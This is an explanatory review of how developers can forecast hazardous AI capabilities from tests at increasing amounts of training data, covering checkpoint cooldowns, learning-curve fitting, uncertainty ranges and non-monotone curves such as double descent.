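# Predicting dangerous AI capabilities from performance as training data grows

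## What it means to monitor a model as its training data grows

Staged-data monitoring means testing a language model, or a series of models, at increasing amounts of training data to predict what later versions will be able to do. The predictions matter most for hazardous capabilities, which are skills that could enable severe harm. The two usual examples are giving substantial help with biological weapons and carrying out cyberattacks largely without human help. A developer who discovers such a skill after training can still restrict access to the model, but can no longer change the training data or stop the run. The question is therefore whether developers can use tests at small amounts of data to predict a hazardous capability early enough to act.

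Researchers disagree about how well monitoring a model during training can warn of dangerous capabilities. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) compares studying only finished models to performing autopsies, and argues that watching a model during training could reveal the precursors of unsafe behavior while developers can still intervene. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They argue that if a small increase in scale or training time can produce a new capability, tests partway through training give limited assurance about the final model. Which view is closer to the truth probably varies by capability, and it depends a good deal on how the tests add the data.

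### The basic terms

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. After every batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right tokens more probable. Each adjustment is called a step, and a setting called the learning rate controls how large the adjustments are. Nobody programs in individual skills, so developers have to test for them, as CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer on emergent capabilities.

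Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and it is measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5 percent on (geometric) average, and a loss of 1.9 nats means about 15 percent. Loss usually falls smoothly as data grows, often close to a power law. Researchers disagree about whether it indicates anything about particular skills.

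A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model partway through training. A seed is the random starting state of a run, and comparing runs that differ only in seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or fine-tuning.

### Learning curves and training curves

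A learning curve plots performance against the size of the training set, with a separately trained model at each size. A training curve can look almost identical, but it plots performance against the data or steps processed so far within one run. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, write a learning curve as C(a, s), the error of learning algorithm a averaged over training sets of size s and over seeds. A training curve is C(a, s, t), where s stays fixed and only the number of iterations t grows. In the classical setting, then, a training curve shows how much a learner can gain from a fixed set of examples, while a learning curve shows the effect of adding new ones.

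Each point on a learning curve is an estimate, so *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of such curves, uses repeated training runs at each training set size. A forecaster also cannot assume the curve's shape in advance. Viering and Loog (2021) reviewed the literature in *The Shape of Learning Curves* and could not identify a universal model.

Language-model pretraining blurs the distinction between a training curve and a learning curve. Pretraining runs often pass over most of their text only once or a few times, so the horizontal axis of a training curve mostly counts fresh data. The training curve still isn't a reliable learning curve, because the model at the halfway point is usually not the one that the developer would have produced by planning for half the data.

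### Checkpoints of a single run

Testing checkpoints is the cheapest way to measure performance as training data grows, because the developer is already paying for the training and only the tests cost extra. The main problem is that a checkpoint taken before the learning rate is lowered can understate what a finished model with the same amount of data could do. High rates help a model explore early in training, and lowering the rate near the end lets the parameters settle, which quickly improves performance.

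Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the problem for the once-standard cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate toward a planned end point. Much earlier in a schedule planned for 130 billion tokens, a model has a higher loss than one whose schedule ended at that point. They thought relying on these early losses had helped mislead Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), whose *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* recommended spending extra compute mostly on larger models and little on more data. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) cites two analyses that attribute the discrepancy between the two papers to other causes, but still maintains that measuring a model's real performance, especially on practical tasks, requires lowering the learning rate first.

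The paper's proposed remedy is to hold the learning rate constant for most of training and branch off a short "cooldown" for each measurement, while the main run continues unaffected. In runs of up to 200,000 steps, cooldowns lasting 5 to 20 percent of the steps performed about as well as the cosine schedule.

Large projects now test models by running cooldowns, in which the learning rate is reduced, from several points in training. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, branched their 8-billion-parameter Japanese model so that cooldowns ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Scores improved rapidly in every branch. They jumped again when the final cooldown began, after about 10 trillion tokens, most noticeably on a set of reasoning problems and on grade-school mathematics. Extrapolating from checkpoints taken before any cooldown would have underestimated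 the final scores, even with a perfect fit to the trend so far, and underestimation is the more dangerous error when the capability is hazardous.

The late stages of training can improve a model's performance more than much of the training before them. *How2Everything* (2026) scores models on writing step-by-step procedures for everyday goals. The score of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 rose from 7.66 to 10.43 over the last 60 percent of its pretraining steps. After midtraining, a shorter stage on a different mix of data, it reached 22.29.

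*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model trained on 25 trillion tokens, estimates that about four cooldown branches would have used 4 trillion tokens, or 16 percent of the pretraining compute. The developers instead averaged the parameters of recent checkpoints, which takes very little compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the averaged models scored 2 to 4 points higher than the raw checkpoints while the learning rate was constant. Averaging checkpoints seems a sensible minimum for anyone monitoring a run, although it corrects only for the learning rate.

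Plotting skills against training tokens does not correct for changes in the data. The Nemotron run switched to a higher-quality mixture at 80 percent of its tokens, when its learning rate also began to fall, so either change could explain a jump in some skill after that point. Liu and colleagues added mathematics and code after 6.3 trillion tokens and made their batches four times larger at the same time. Plotting that run against steps instead of tokens would make the later data look four times as effective as it was.

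### Separate models on nested datasets

The alternative is to train a new model from scratch at each amount of data. If the datasets are nested, meaning each contains all of the smaller ones, the difference between two neighboring models reflects the added text. Because every model can have a complete learning-rate schedule, this is the design that yields a true learning curve.

Training separate models on an eighth, a quarter and a half of a dataset adds 87.5 percent to the compute needed for the full run, before any repeats. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, but the largest had about 16 billion parameters, and they note that developers can typically train their biggest models only once. In practice, then, developers do separate runs on small models, and the forecast has to extrapolate to larger models as well as to more data.

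*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that most earlier work on language models trained a separate model for every token count, and recommends using intermediate checkpoints as well. This is consistent with the warnings above because the guide is about predicting loss, where many slightly biased points can be more useful than a few unbiased ones. Bias is a bigger problem when predicting whether a dangerous skill will cross a threshold.

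Chance also makes models trained on different amounts of data hard to compare, since separate runs normally differ in seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes and reports that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. That is reassuring about typical runs, but the exceptional run may be the one that matters for safety. A small dataset can also, by chance, leave out most of the few documents that teach a rare skill. Models given less data normally train for fewer steps too, so comparing them with models given more data mixes the effect of new information with that of longer training.

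### Fine-tuning on growing amounts of task data

A third approach keeps pretraining fixed and varies the amount of task-specific data used in fine-tuning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints that scored no better than chance on a task, using subsets of the task data of different sizes. The most informative subsets often had only a few hundred examples. More task data made the skill appear in weaker models. They used that pattern to estimate when the skill would appear in stronger models without fine-tuning.

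Fine-tuning experiments need very little compute compared with pretraining. However, they measure how readily a model can be taught, and a thousand worked examples of a task are not equivalent to a thousand more documents of ordinary text. Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. *No Second Run* (2026) separates the score at the first fine-tuned checkpoint from the rate at which it rises with further data, because a single score would mix the two. Neither alone determines how much data a model needs to reach a target, so a model that starts lower can reach it with less data if its score rises faster.

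Developers can also combine designs. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers took checkpoints from one run of a 1-billion-parameter model and trained a copy of each for another 5 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. They then gave every copy the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers), so the copies differed only in their number of pretraining tokens. This is about as clean as a comparison within one run can be, but it covers only one small model.

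### Why data rarely grows alone

Forecasts often state their reach in compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Turning that into data requires a formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues explain the factor of six by counting the operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

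At a fixed model size, four times the compute means four times the tokens, but developers with more compute usually build larger models too. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that, to minimize loss at a given compute budget, parameters and tokens should each grow roughly with the square root of compute. Four times the compute then means a model about twice the size, trained on about twice the tokens (2.0 to 2.1 times across their three estimation methods). The older recommendation from Kaplan and colleagues would mean only about 1.5 times the tokens.

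A forecast covers more data growth when a developer keeps training the same model. In some cases, Snell and colleagues could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have a skill. A developer who keeps training the same model would use that compute on four times the data, while one who scales model and data together would only double the data and end up with a different model from the one tested.

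Compute does not determine the amount of training data either. The rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues is about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers often go far beyond it to get a small model that is cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their rule, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²³ operations. The 8-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4 model used about 5 × 10²³ operations in pretraining, on 10.5 trillion tokens. A warning stated only in terms of compute would place the two models close together, although LLM-jp-4 was trained on 7.5 times as much text.

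### What counts as a successful warning

To score a warning, evaluators must first define when a capability counts as having arrived by specifying a test, a threshold and a level of elicitation. Elicitation is easy to neglect, but if testers improve their prompts halfway through a training run, a capability can seem to arrive when only the testing has changed. *No Second Run* takes the best result across several test protocols at each checkpoint, because any single protocol may understate the model's ability.

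The tests also have to be quick enough to repeat. CSET describes a RAND experiment in which groups of researchers, with and without a language model, spent hundreds of hours devising biological attack plans for others to score. Trials of this kind took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and carry out. No developer can do that at every checkpoint, so monitoring relies on faster substitutes. CSET adds that evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

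Given a definition of arrival, four measures describe how good a warning is:

- Lead time is the interval between the warning and the arrival of the capability, in data, compute, steps or days.
- A false alarm is a warning in a run where the capability never arrives.
- A miss is an arrival without an earlier warning.
- Accuracy of the predicted arrival point is the distance between the forecast and the actual arrival, along with how often the stated range contains it.

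Suppose a monitor warns at 8 trillion training tokens that a model will gain a skill at 14 trillion, and the model gains it at 16 trillion. The lead time is 8 trillion tokens, and the forecast was 2 trillion tokens too early. If this happens within one run at a steady pace, the time from the warning to the skill equals the time from the start of training to the warning.

No single measure is enough to judge an alarm. One that sounds at the first checkpoint of every run has the longest possible lead time and no misses, but it is useless because it sounds whether or not the dangerous capability will appear. A high detection rate can also mislead, because it can include alarms that come too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) shows this for a different problem, language models that fall into repetitive loops while writing. On one model, Mistral, the alarms caught 99 percent of failures,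 but the typical first alarm came after the loop had begun.

False alarms are the hardest of the four to count, because counting them requires runs in which the capability never appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) created such runs for a simple form of pattern copying by removing the necessary data or altering the model's design. In a blind test on ten new seeds, the skill appeared within the predicted range all ten times. At 95 percent confidence, that result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent.

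The two errors also differ in their consequences. Barez and colleagues recount an argument from research on forecasting which passages a model will memorize. There, a miss means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm only means discarding a trial run that used little compute. With hazardous capabilities, a miss is worse still, but a false alarm could also do more damage by halting a very large run for nothing. Barez and colleagues also point out that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signals is retrospective. Researchers studied the finished mechanism, then went back through saved checkpoints to find what had preceded it. A lead time measured that way shows that a signal existed, but not whether anyone would have known to look for it.

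## Fitting a learning curve and projecting it forward

A warning has lead time only if it comes from measurements made before the capability arrives, so someone has to extend a curve past its last measured point. The usual tool is a formula with three constants:

error = a + b·n^(−c)

Here n is the amount of training data, and a is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data. The term b·n^(−c) is the part of the error that more data can remove. The constant b sets how large that part is, and the exponent c sets how fast it shrinks as n grows. Halving it takes four times the data when c = 0.5 and about 1,000 times the data when c = 0.1.

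### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains separate models on 10, 20 and 40 billion tokens, and they fail 60, 52 and 45.6 percent of the questions on a test. The developer wants to predict the failure rate at 400 billion tokens and how much data would bring it down to 30 percent, the threshold for concern.

Because each dataset is twice the size of the last, the floor follows directly from the three errors e₁, e₂ and e₃:

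a = (e₁e₃ − e₂²) / (e₁ + e₃ − 2e₂) = (0.2736 − 0.2704) / (1.056 − 1.040) = 0.20

Subtracting the floor of 20 percent leaves 40, 32 and 25.6 points of removable error. Each doubling of the data leaves 80 percent of that error, so c is about 0.32 and b is about 0.84, with n in billions of tokens. Ten times the data leaves about 48 percent of it, so the projected failure rate at 400 billion tokens is 20 + 12.2 = 32.2 percent. The curve reaches the threshold at about 740 billion tokens.

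The floor is the least reliable part of the fit. Calculating it involves dividing one small difference by another, so a tiny change in a measurement can change the result a lot. In the table below, only the third measurement changes.

| Failure rate at 40 billion tokens | Estimated floor a | Exponent c | Projected rate at 400 billion | Data needed to reach 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.4% | 14.3% | 0.28 | 30.7% | 470 billion |
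| 45.6% | 20.0% | 0.32 | 32.2% | 740 billion |
| 45.8% | 24.4% | 0.37 | 33.6% | 1,560 billion |
| 46.2% | 30.9% | 0.46 | 36.2% | never |

Raising the floor from 20 to 24.4 percent changes the forecast at 400 billion tokens by less than 2 points, but more than doubles the data needed to reach the threshold. At 20 billion tokens a day, the predicted date of reaching it moves from day 37 to day 78. The curve is nearly flat by then, so a small error in its height causes a large error in the predicted date.

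Real measurements are much noisier than this. On a test of 1,000 questions, a failure rate near 46 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and reducing that to 0.2 would take about 62,000 questions. Using the same questions at every data size cancels part of the noise. Measuring at more data sizes also helps, particularly if they widen the range. With four or more data points, the curve no longer passes through all of them, so fitting software picks the constants that minimize the overall mismatch.

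### From digit recognition to language models

In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues used this formula at AT&T Bell Laboratories to decide whether to train a new network for reading handwritten digits on all 60,000 examples, which would take three weeks. From three measurements on up to 12,000 examples, they predicted that after training on the full set, its error would be less than half that of the older network. The result of the full run agreed well with the prediction.

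They also had a second way to find the floor. A model's error on its own training examples usually starts below the floor and rises toward it as data grows, while its error on new examples falls toward it from above. If both approach the floor at the same rate, their average equals it at every data size. This method doesn't help much in language-model pretraining, where little text repeats, so the two errors are close together. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) follows Hoffmann and colleagues in using training loss to estimate loss on new text.

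In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues tested the idea much more broadly, on translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on nested or random subsets of each dataset, roughly doubling the size each time. They mostly found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, lower than the 0.5 or 1 that theory had suggested. For models predicting the next word, the exponent was about 0.066, so doubling the data lowered the loss by only about 4 percent. Better architectures shifted the curves down without making them steeper.

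They divide a full learning curve into three regions. In the first, the model has very little data and does no better than guessing. In the second, its error falls as a power law in the amount of training data, and in the third, the curve levels off. Their image classifiers stayed close to guessing until they had roughly 25 images per class. A forecaster whose measurements all come from the first region has no power law to fit, and could mistake the flat start for error that has levelled off at a high value.

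The floor can also come from the model's limited size. In the speech experiments, a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A developer who tests only small models could therefore conclude that a skill has leveled off when a larger model would keep improving.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted language-model loss on datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, with an exponent of about 0.095 and no floor at all. Ten times the data then lowers the loss by about 20 percent. They saw no bend in their measurements, but noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. Hoffmann and colleagues added a floor and combined model size and data in one formula, which Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe as probably the most popular form today:

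L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited data. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) attributes the second term to the limits of a network with N parameters, and the third to training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. For a model of fixed size, the first two terms don't change as data grows, so their sum is the constant a in the simpler formula.

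### What the formula predicts well

These formulas work best for predicting average loss over a large body of ordinary text. Kaplan and colleagues found that they hold even for text unlike the training data, where the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in step with the loss on text like the training data.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, compared several methods for predicting the later part of a curve from the earlier part. The three-constant formula was typically off by about 0.1 percent on a small set of language-modeling curves, and by about 11 percent on curves for recognizing Caltech101 images from a few examples. Language-model curves can also be hard to predict. On 192 curves from the collection behind *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, the typical error was about 5 percent,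 excluding a few failed fits.

With the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, a 5 percent error in predicted loss corresponds to about 1.7 times the data. A forecast that is good enough for planning a budget can therefore be quite wrong about when a loss target will be reached.

Average loss is also a poor guide to any one rare skill. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, shows why with a simple model. A learner meets situations at random and masters each one the first time it appears. Its error is the probability that it hasn't mastered the next situation. If all K situations are equally common, the error after t encounters is about e^(−t/K), an exponential curve. If a few are common and a long tail are rare, the error follows a power law. The total error falls smoothly in both cases, although the learner acquires each skill all at once. A situation that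 comes up once in a million encounters contributes at most one millionth to the average error, so mastering it would not visibly change the curve.

Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalization from one situation to another, which is a serious omission for language models. His broader point probably still holds. He identifies three different mechanisms that produce curves of the same shape, so a good fit doesn't show what is happening inside the learner. A developer who doesn't know why a curve has its shape has no reason to expect it to continue except that it has been regular so far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different ranges can have different slopes.

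### Why a warning needs a range

A point fit gives one set of constants and therefore one future curve. In the worked example, it would predict that the capability appears at 740 billion tokens, without showing that the measurements are almost as consistent with it appearing at 470 billion tokens or never. For a developer who needs time to prepare, the earliest plausible arrival often matters more than the most likely one.

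Even experienced teams have published ranges that were far too narrow. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data behind the Hoffmann formula from published plots and fitted the formula again. The original constants did not match the data, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early and partly because the original paper had rounded them. Ranges as narrow as those published would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected fit agreed with the other two methods in the original paper, so the problem was more in the fitting and reporting than in the formula.

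Careful fitting would not remove the problem. The standard procedure starts a search from a grid of initial guesses (4,500 in the original version) and keeps the constants with the smallest mismatch. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for other constants that fit almost as well and, in an artificial example, found two curves whose mismatch was within 1 percent of the best possible. At 300 times the largest training compute, the two curves differed by a factor of about 75 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

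They then looked at four real sets of training runs, including one for Llama 3, Meta's language model. Curves that fitted at least as well as the standard result gave compute projections that differed by factors of 14 to 146. These comparisons assumed 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the number of tokens. Measured in tokens, the projections therefore extended to about 17 times the size of the largest run and differed by factors of about 4 to 12. Part of the spread comes from imperfect fitting, since the standard fits fell short of the best possible by 2 to 180 percent. The spread could also be larger, because the search may have missed more extreme curves and the analysis leaves out chance differences between training runs.

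Mlodozeniec and Frei propose a method that divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and discards every box that provably cannot contain a good fit. The remaining boxes give a guaranteed range of forecasts. In their artificial example, computing each end of the range takes under a minute for the three-constant formula, but the five-constant formula requires too much computation at tight tolerances.

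The choice of training runs also affects the range. If every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, model size and data always grow together, so their effects are hard to separate. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves that in this case the uncertainty in the constant A grows without limit as the exponents α and β approach each other. To forecast the effect of adding data, which is usually the goal in staged-data monitoring, a developer should include some models trained on unusually little or unusually large amounts of data for their size.

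### Bayesian projection

A Bayesian forecast starts with a prior, which describes how plausible different curves are before any measurements, and updates it with the measurements to give a probability for each possible future value. The traditional method is to draw many sets of constants for the curve's formula, in proportion to how plausible they are, and look at the spread of the resulting curves. This is slow, and the forecaster still has to choose the formula first.

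Lee and colleagues use a prior-data fitted network instead. This is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, trained to continue curves. It works in three steps:

1. A program generates artificial curves with random noise. Some fall smoothly, some fall in several stretches with different slopes, and some fall, rise and fall again.
2. The program hides the later part of each curve, and the network learns to predict it from the earlier part. Training used 1.6 million artificial curves.
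3. Given measurements from a real curve, the network outputs a probability distribution for each later point in a single pass, without fitting any constants.

On the 192 language-model curves, the network's typical error was 2.7 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the three-constant formula and 4.1 percent for the best of the point fits. On the simple language-modeling curves, the network did slightly worse than the three-constant formula. A developer can also use the forecasts to find the data size where the prediction is least certain, which can help in deciding what to measure next.

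The ranges are better than those of most alternatives but still not very reliable. Lee and colleagues measured the squared difference between the stated confidence and how often the true value fell within the stated range. The average across the 192 curves was 0.0615, which corresponds to a gap of about 25 percentage points. Short curves probably inflate that figure, because the few points on a short curve tend to fall inside or outside the range together. Even so, a developer should check a stated 90 percent range against past forecasts before relying on it.

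More fundamentally, the range depends on what the prior allows. When the visible part of an artificial curve ended in a falling stretch, the hidden part always continued that stretch. Lee and colleagues chose this because almost anything could happen after an unexpected break, and allowing for one would make every forecast very vague. As a result, their network did not predict an upturn when it was shown only a single falling stretch. For the same reason, its range would not cover a skill that suddenly began to improve much faster, which is the case a safety team most wants to know about. The range is best read as a forecast that assumes the current trend continues.

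### How often learning curves misbehave

These projections are easiest when a curve is well-behaved, meaning that more data never hurts (monotone) and each extra example helps less than the one before (convex). *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) describes several ways in which more data can hurt, including peaking and dipping. Peaking, where the error rises temporarily, typically occurs when the number of examples is close to the model's capacity. In dipping, performance eventually gets worse and never recovers, even with unlimited data.

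The best count of such curves comes from the Learning Curves Database. The analysis of version 1.0 found that the large majority of curves were mostly well-behaved. Yan, Mohr and Viering revisited that conclusion in *LCDB 1.1*, which covers 265 datasets instead of 196 and measures each curve at four times as many training set sizes. The sizes start at 16 examples and grow by about 9 percent at each step. Each point is an average over 25 repeats with different splits of the data.

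Their test for a reversal first finds the largest increase in error between any smaller and any larger dataset. A paired t-test then checks whether that increase is statistically significant across the 25 repeats. Because a long curve has many pairs, they apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 percent significance level by the number of pairs. A curve with 50 sizes has 1,225 pairs, so a reversal counts only if chance would produce one that strong less than about 0.004 percent of the time. The test for convexity is similar but uses sets of three sizes.

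Even with this strict test, 14.4 percent of the curves were ill-behaved when the input data was not rescaled. About 10 percent were nonmonotone and a similar share were nonconvex, with much overlap. In version 1.0, 8.1 percent were ill-behaved by the same test. The earlier analysis had compared only neighboring sizes, which misses slow increases, and had measured too few sizes to detect many short ones. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since about 86 percent of the curves were well-behaved. A forecaster who assumed that all of them were would be wrong about one time in seven on this collection.

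Peaking accounted for 4.7 percent of curves and dipping for 7.8 percent. These two labels are less certain than the overall count. The database can only show whether a curve ends significantly above an earlier point, so some of the dips might recover with more data. The test also allows up to 5 percent false positives in the worst case, so the overall rate of peaking could be noise, though noise could not explain the much higher rates for some learning methods.

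The share of ill-behaved curves varies greatly between methods. The next table shows it for a selection of methods, with the inputs unscaled, scaled to a fixed range (min-max scaling), or adjusted to the same average and spread (standardization).

| Method | Unscaled | Min-max | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
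| Nearest centroid (picks the class with the closest average) | 7.9% | 21.5% | 13.2% |
| Ridge classifier (a linear model that penalizes large coefficients) | 17.0% | 4.2% | 17.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 27.9% | 26.8% | 16.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis (a linear model of class averages and spread) | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Sigmoid support vector machine (a classifier with curved boundaries) | 58.1% | 55.5% | 42.6% |

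Rescaling helps some methods and harms others, and over the whole database standardization only reduced the rate to 11.8 percent. Many of the peaks in the learning curves of multilayer perceptrons came at the same few dataset sizes, where the software's last batch happened to contain only one or a few examples, and training then converged badly. A bump in a capability curve may likewise have a technical cause, and it's worth looking for one before concluding that the model has lost or gained a skill.

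Nonmonotone curves are also much harder to fit. *LCDB 1.1* used a four-constant power law and found that the average squared error (on a logarithmic scale) was over ten times larger on nonmonotone curves than on monotone ones. This is as expected, because the formula can't bend upward after falling. The comparison covers only points that the formula was fitted to, so it doesn't measure how much worse the projections would be.

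Curves for different methods can also cross. In a group of methods whose curves often crossed, a selection procedure that began with 16 examples missed both of the best two methods in about 80 percent of cases. Starting with 59 examples worked better. Similarly, when a developer compares two training recipes on small amounts of data, the one that looks less capable, and perhaps less dangerous, may overtake the other with more data.

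None of these percentages carries over to language models. The database consists of classifiers trained with default settings, usually on small tables of data. Language models train on far more data, and researchers judge them by different measures. The difficulty of finding a reversal with few measurements probably does carry over. The training runs that Mlodozeniec and Frei studied had one seed each, so they provide no repeats for a t-test like the one above.

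## Curves that reverse or break as data is added

A power law with a floor can only fall and level off, whatever its three constants are, so it can't fit an error curve that rises, or one that stays flat for a long stretch and then drops. Real curves sometimes take either shape, and about one in ten in the LCDB 1.1 database rose somewhere. A temporary rise in error makes a model look less capable than it will be with more data. A sharp drop after a flat stretch can happen before a monitor has any trend to project.

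### Why error can peak as examples are added

Linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, is about the simplest learner that more data can make worse. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) studies a version with d features and n examples. The features are independent and normally distributed, and each label is the true weighted sum plus noise with variance σ². The signal strength, S, is the sum of the squared true weights. The learner starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them by gradient descent, with nothing to prevent it from fitting every label exactly when an exact fit exists.

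The excess error is the average squared error on new examples beyond the unavoidable σ². With fewer examples than features (n < d − 1), it is

excess error = S·(1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n − 1)

and with more examples than features (n > d + 1), it is

excess error = σ²·d/(n − d − 1)

Nakkiran gives the large-d versions, which lack the −1 in the denominators. Including it makes the averages exact for normally distributed features.

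The first term is the part of the signal that the training data doesn't reveal. The n training examples reveal the true weights along only n of d directions, so a share 1 − n/d is missing. The second term comes from noise, and it grows rapidly as n approaches d. When n is much smaller than d, many sets of weights fit all the labels, and gradient descent finds the smallest. At n = d only one set fits, and it reproduces the noise in every label, even if that requires very large weights.

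Weights become extreme near the peak because fitting one more noisy label requires a large change in them. With 90 examples and 100 features, only about a tenth of a new example's squared length lies in directions that the earlier examples don't cover. Changing the weights in the covered directions would spoil the fit to the earlier labels, so the weights have to change a lot in the uncovered directions to fit the new label's noise. Once the number of examples is well above the number of features, no set of weights fits every label, and the noise in different examples starts to average out.

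The table gives the excess error for d = 100, S = 1 and σ² = 0.25. The last column shows the error with a remedy explained below.

| Examples n | No regularization | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 2.60 | 0.43 |
| 110 | 2.78 | 0.35 |
| 150 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Without regularization, a learner with 130 examples does worse than one with 50. In the large-d formula, the error starts to rise at n = d·(1 − σ/√S), which is 50 examples here, so less noise delays the rise. In Nakkiran's plots, with 1,000 features and σ = 0.1, the rise would start at about 900 examples.

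### Removing the peak

Regularization means discouraging a learner from extreme solutions. Ridge regression does it by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the training error. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that with the best λ, more data never increases the expected error in this setting. The best value is dσ²/S, or 25 in the example, whatever the number of examples. The expected excess error is then the average of a sum over all d directions:

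excess error = Σ σ²/(sᵢ² + λ)

Here sᵢ measures how strongly the training data covers direction i. A new example can only increase the coverage, so every term in the sum can only shrink. Without regularization, the peak comes from directions where sᵢ is close to zero, and the penalty keeps the denominators for those directions from getting tiny.

The proof also covers penalties larger than the best one, so choosing too large a penalty doesn't cause a peak. It assumes that the features are independent and have equal variance. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that ridge regression also behaves well for correlated normal features, but they found a counterexample with non-normal data and noise that varies between inputs. In experiments, tuning the penalty also removed the peak for convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition. In practice, a developer doesn't know σ² or S and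 has to find the penalty by testing.

### Peaks in deep networks and language models

Researchers use the term double descent when error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. In "sample-wise" double descent, this happens as the training set grows. Loog and Viering trace the peak to a linear classifier in 1989, long before deep learning, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it is not specific to neural networks.

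In deep networks, the peak in test error comes where a network can only just fit its training data. It can appear as the network gets wider, as training continues or as the dataset grows. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reproduces a standard demonstration in which image classifiers are trained for up to 4,000 passes over a dataset with 15 percent of its labels deliberately wrong. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) describes how, when two medium-sized networks are trained for the same large number of passes, the one with less data can perform better. Double descent is strongest with noisy labels and weaker when developers stop training early.

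*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) offers a clue to the cause of the peak, though its experiments varied the width of image networks instead of the amount of data. When all training labels were random, the best possible prediction was an equal probability for each of the ten classes, which gives a loss of 2.303 nats. Near the peak, individual networks averaged 8.659 nats because they gave high probability to wrong classes. Averaging the predictions of networks sampled by a noisy training method lowered the loss to 2.303. With 20 percent random labels, averaging ordinary networks also removed the rise in error between two widths, but this required at least 32 networks, which would be too expensive for a large language model.

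*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, including those of Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues. It suggests that common training practices such as early stopping may be the reason.

Researchers can still produce the peak in language models. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) first trained small GPT-style models on random sequences, which can only be memorized. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. When trained on web text instead, they got worse on new text as the dataset approached this capacity, and improved rapidly once it was larger. The dataset had about 100,000 sequences near the turning point. If these runs used the same settings as the random-sequence experiments (a million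 steps of 2,048 sequences each), the models went through the data about 20,000 times.

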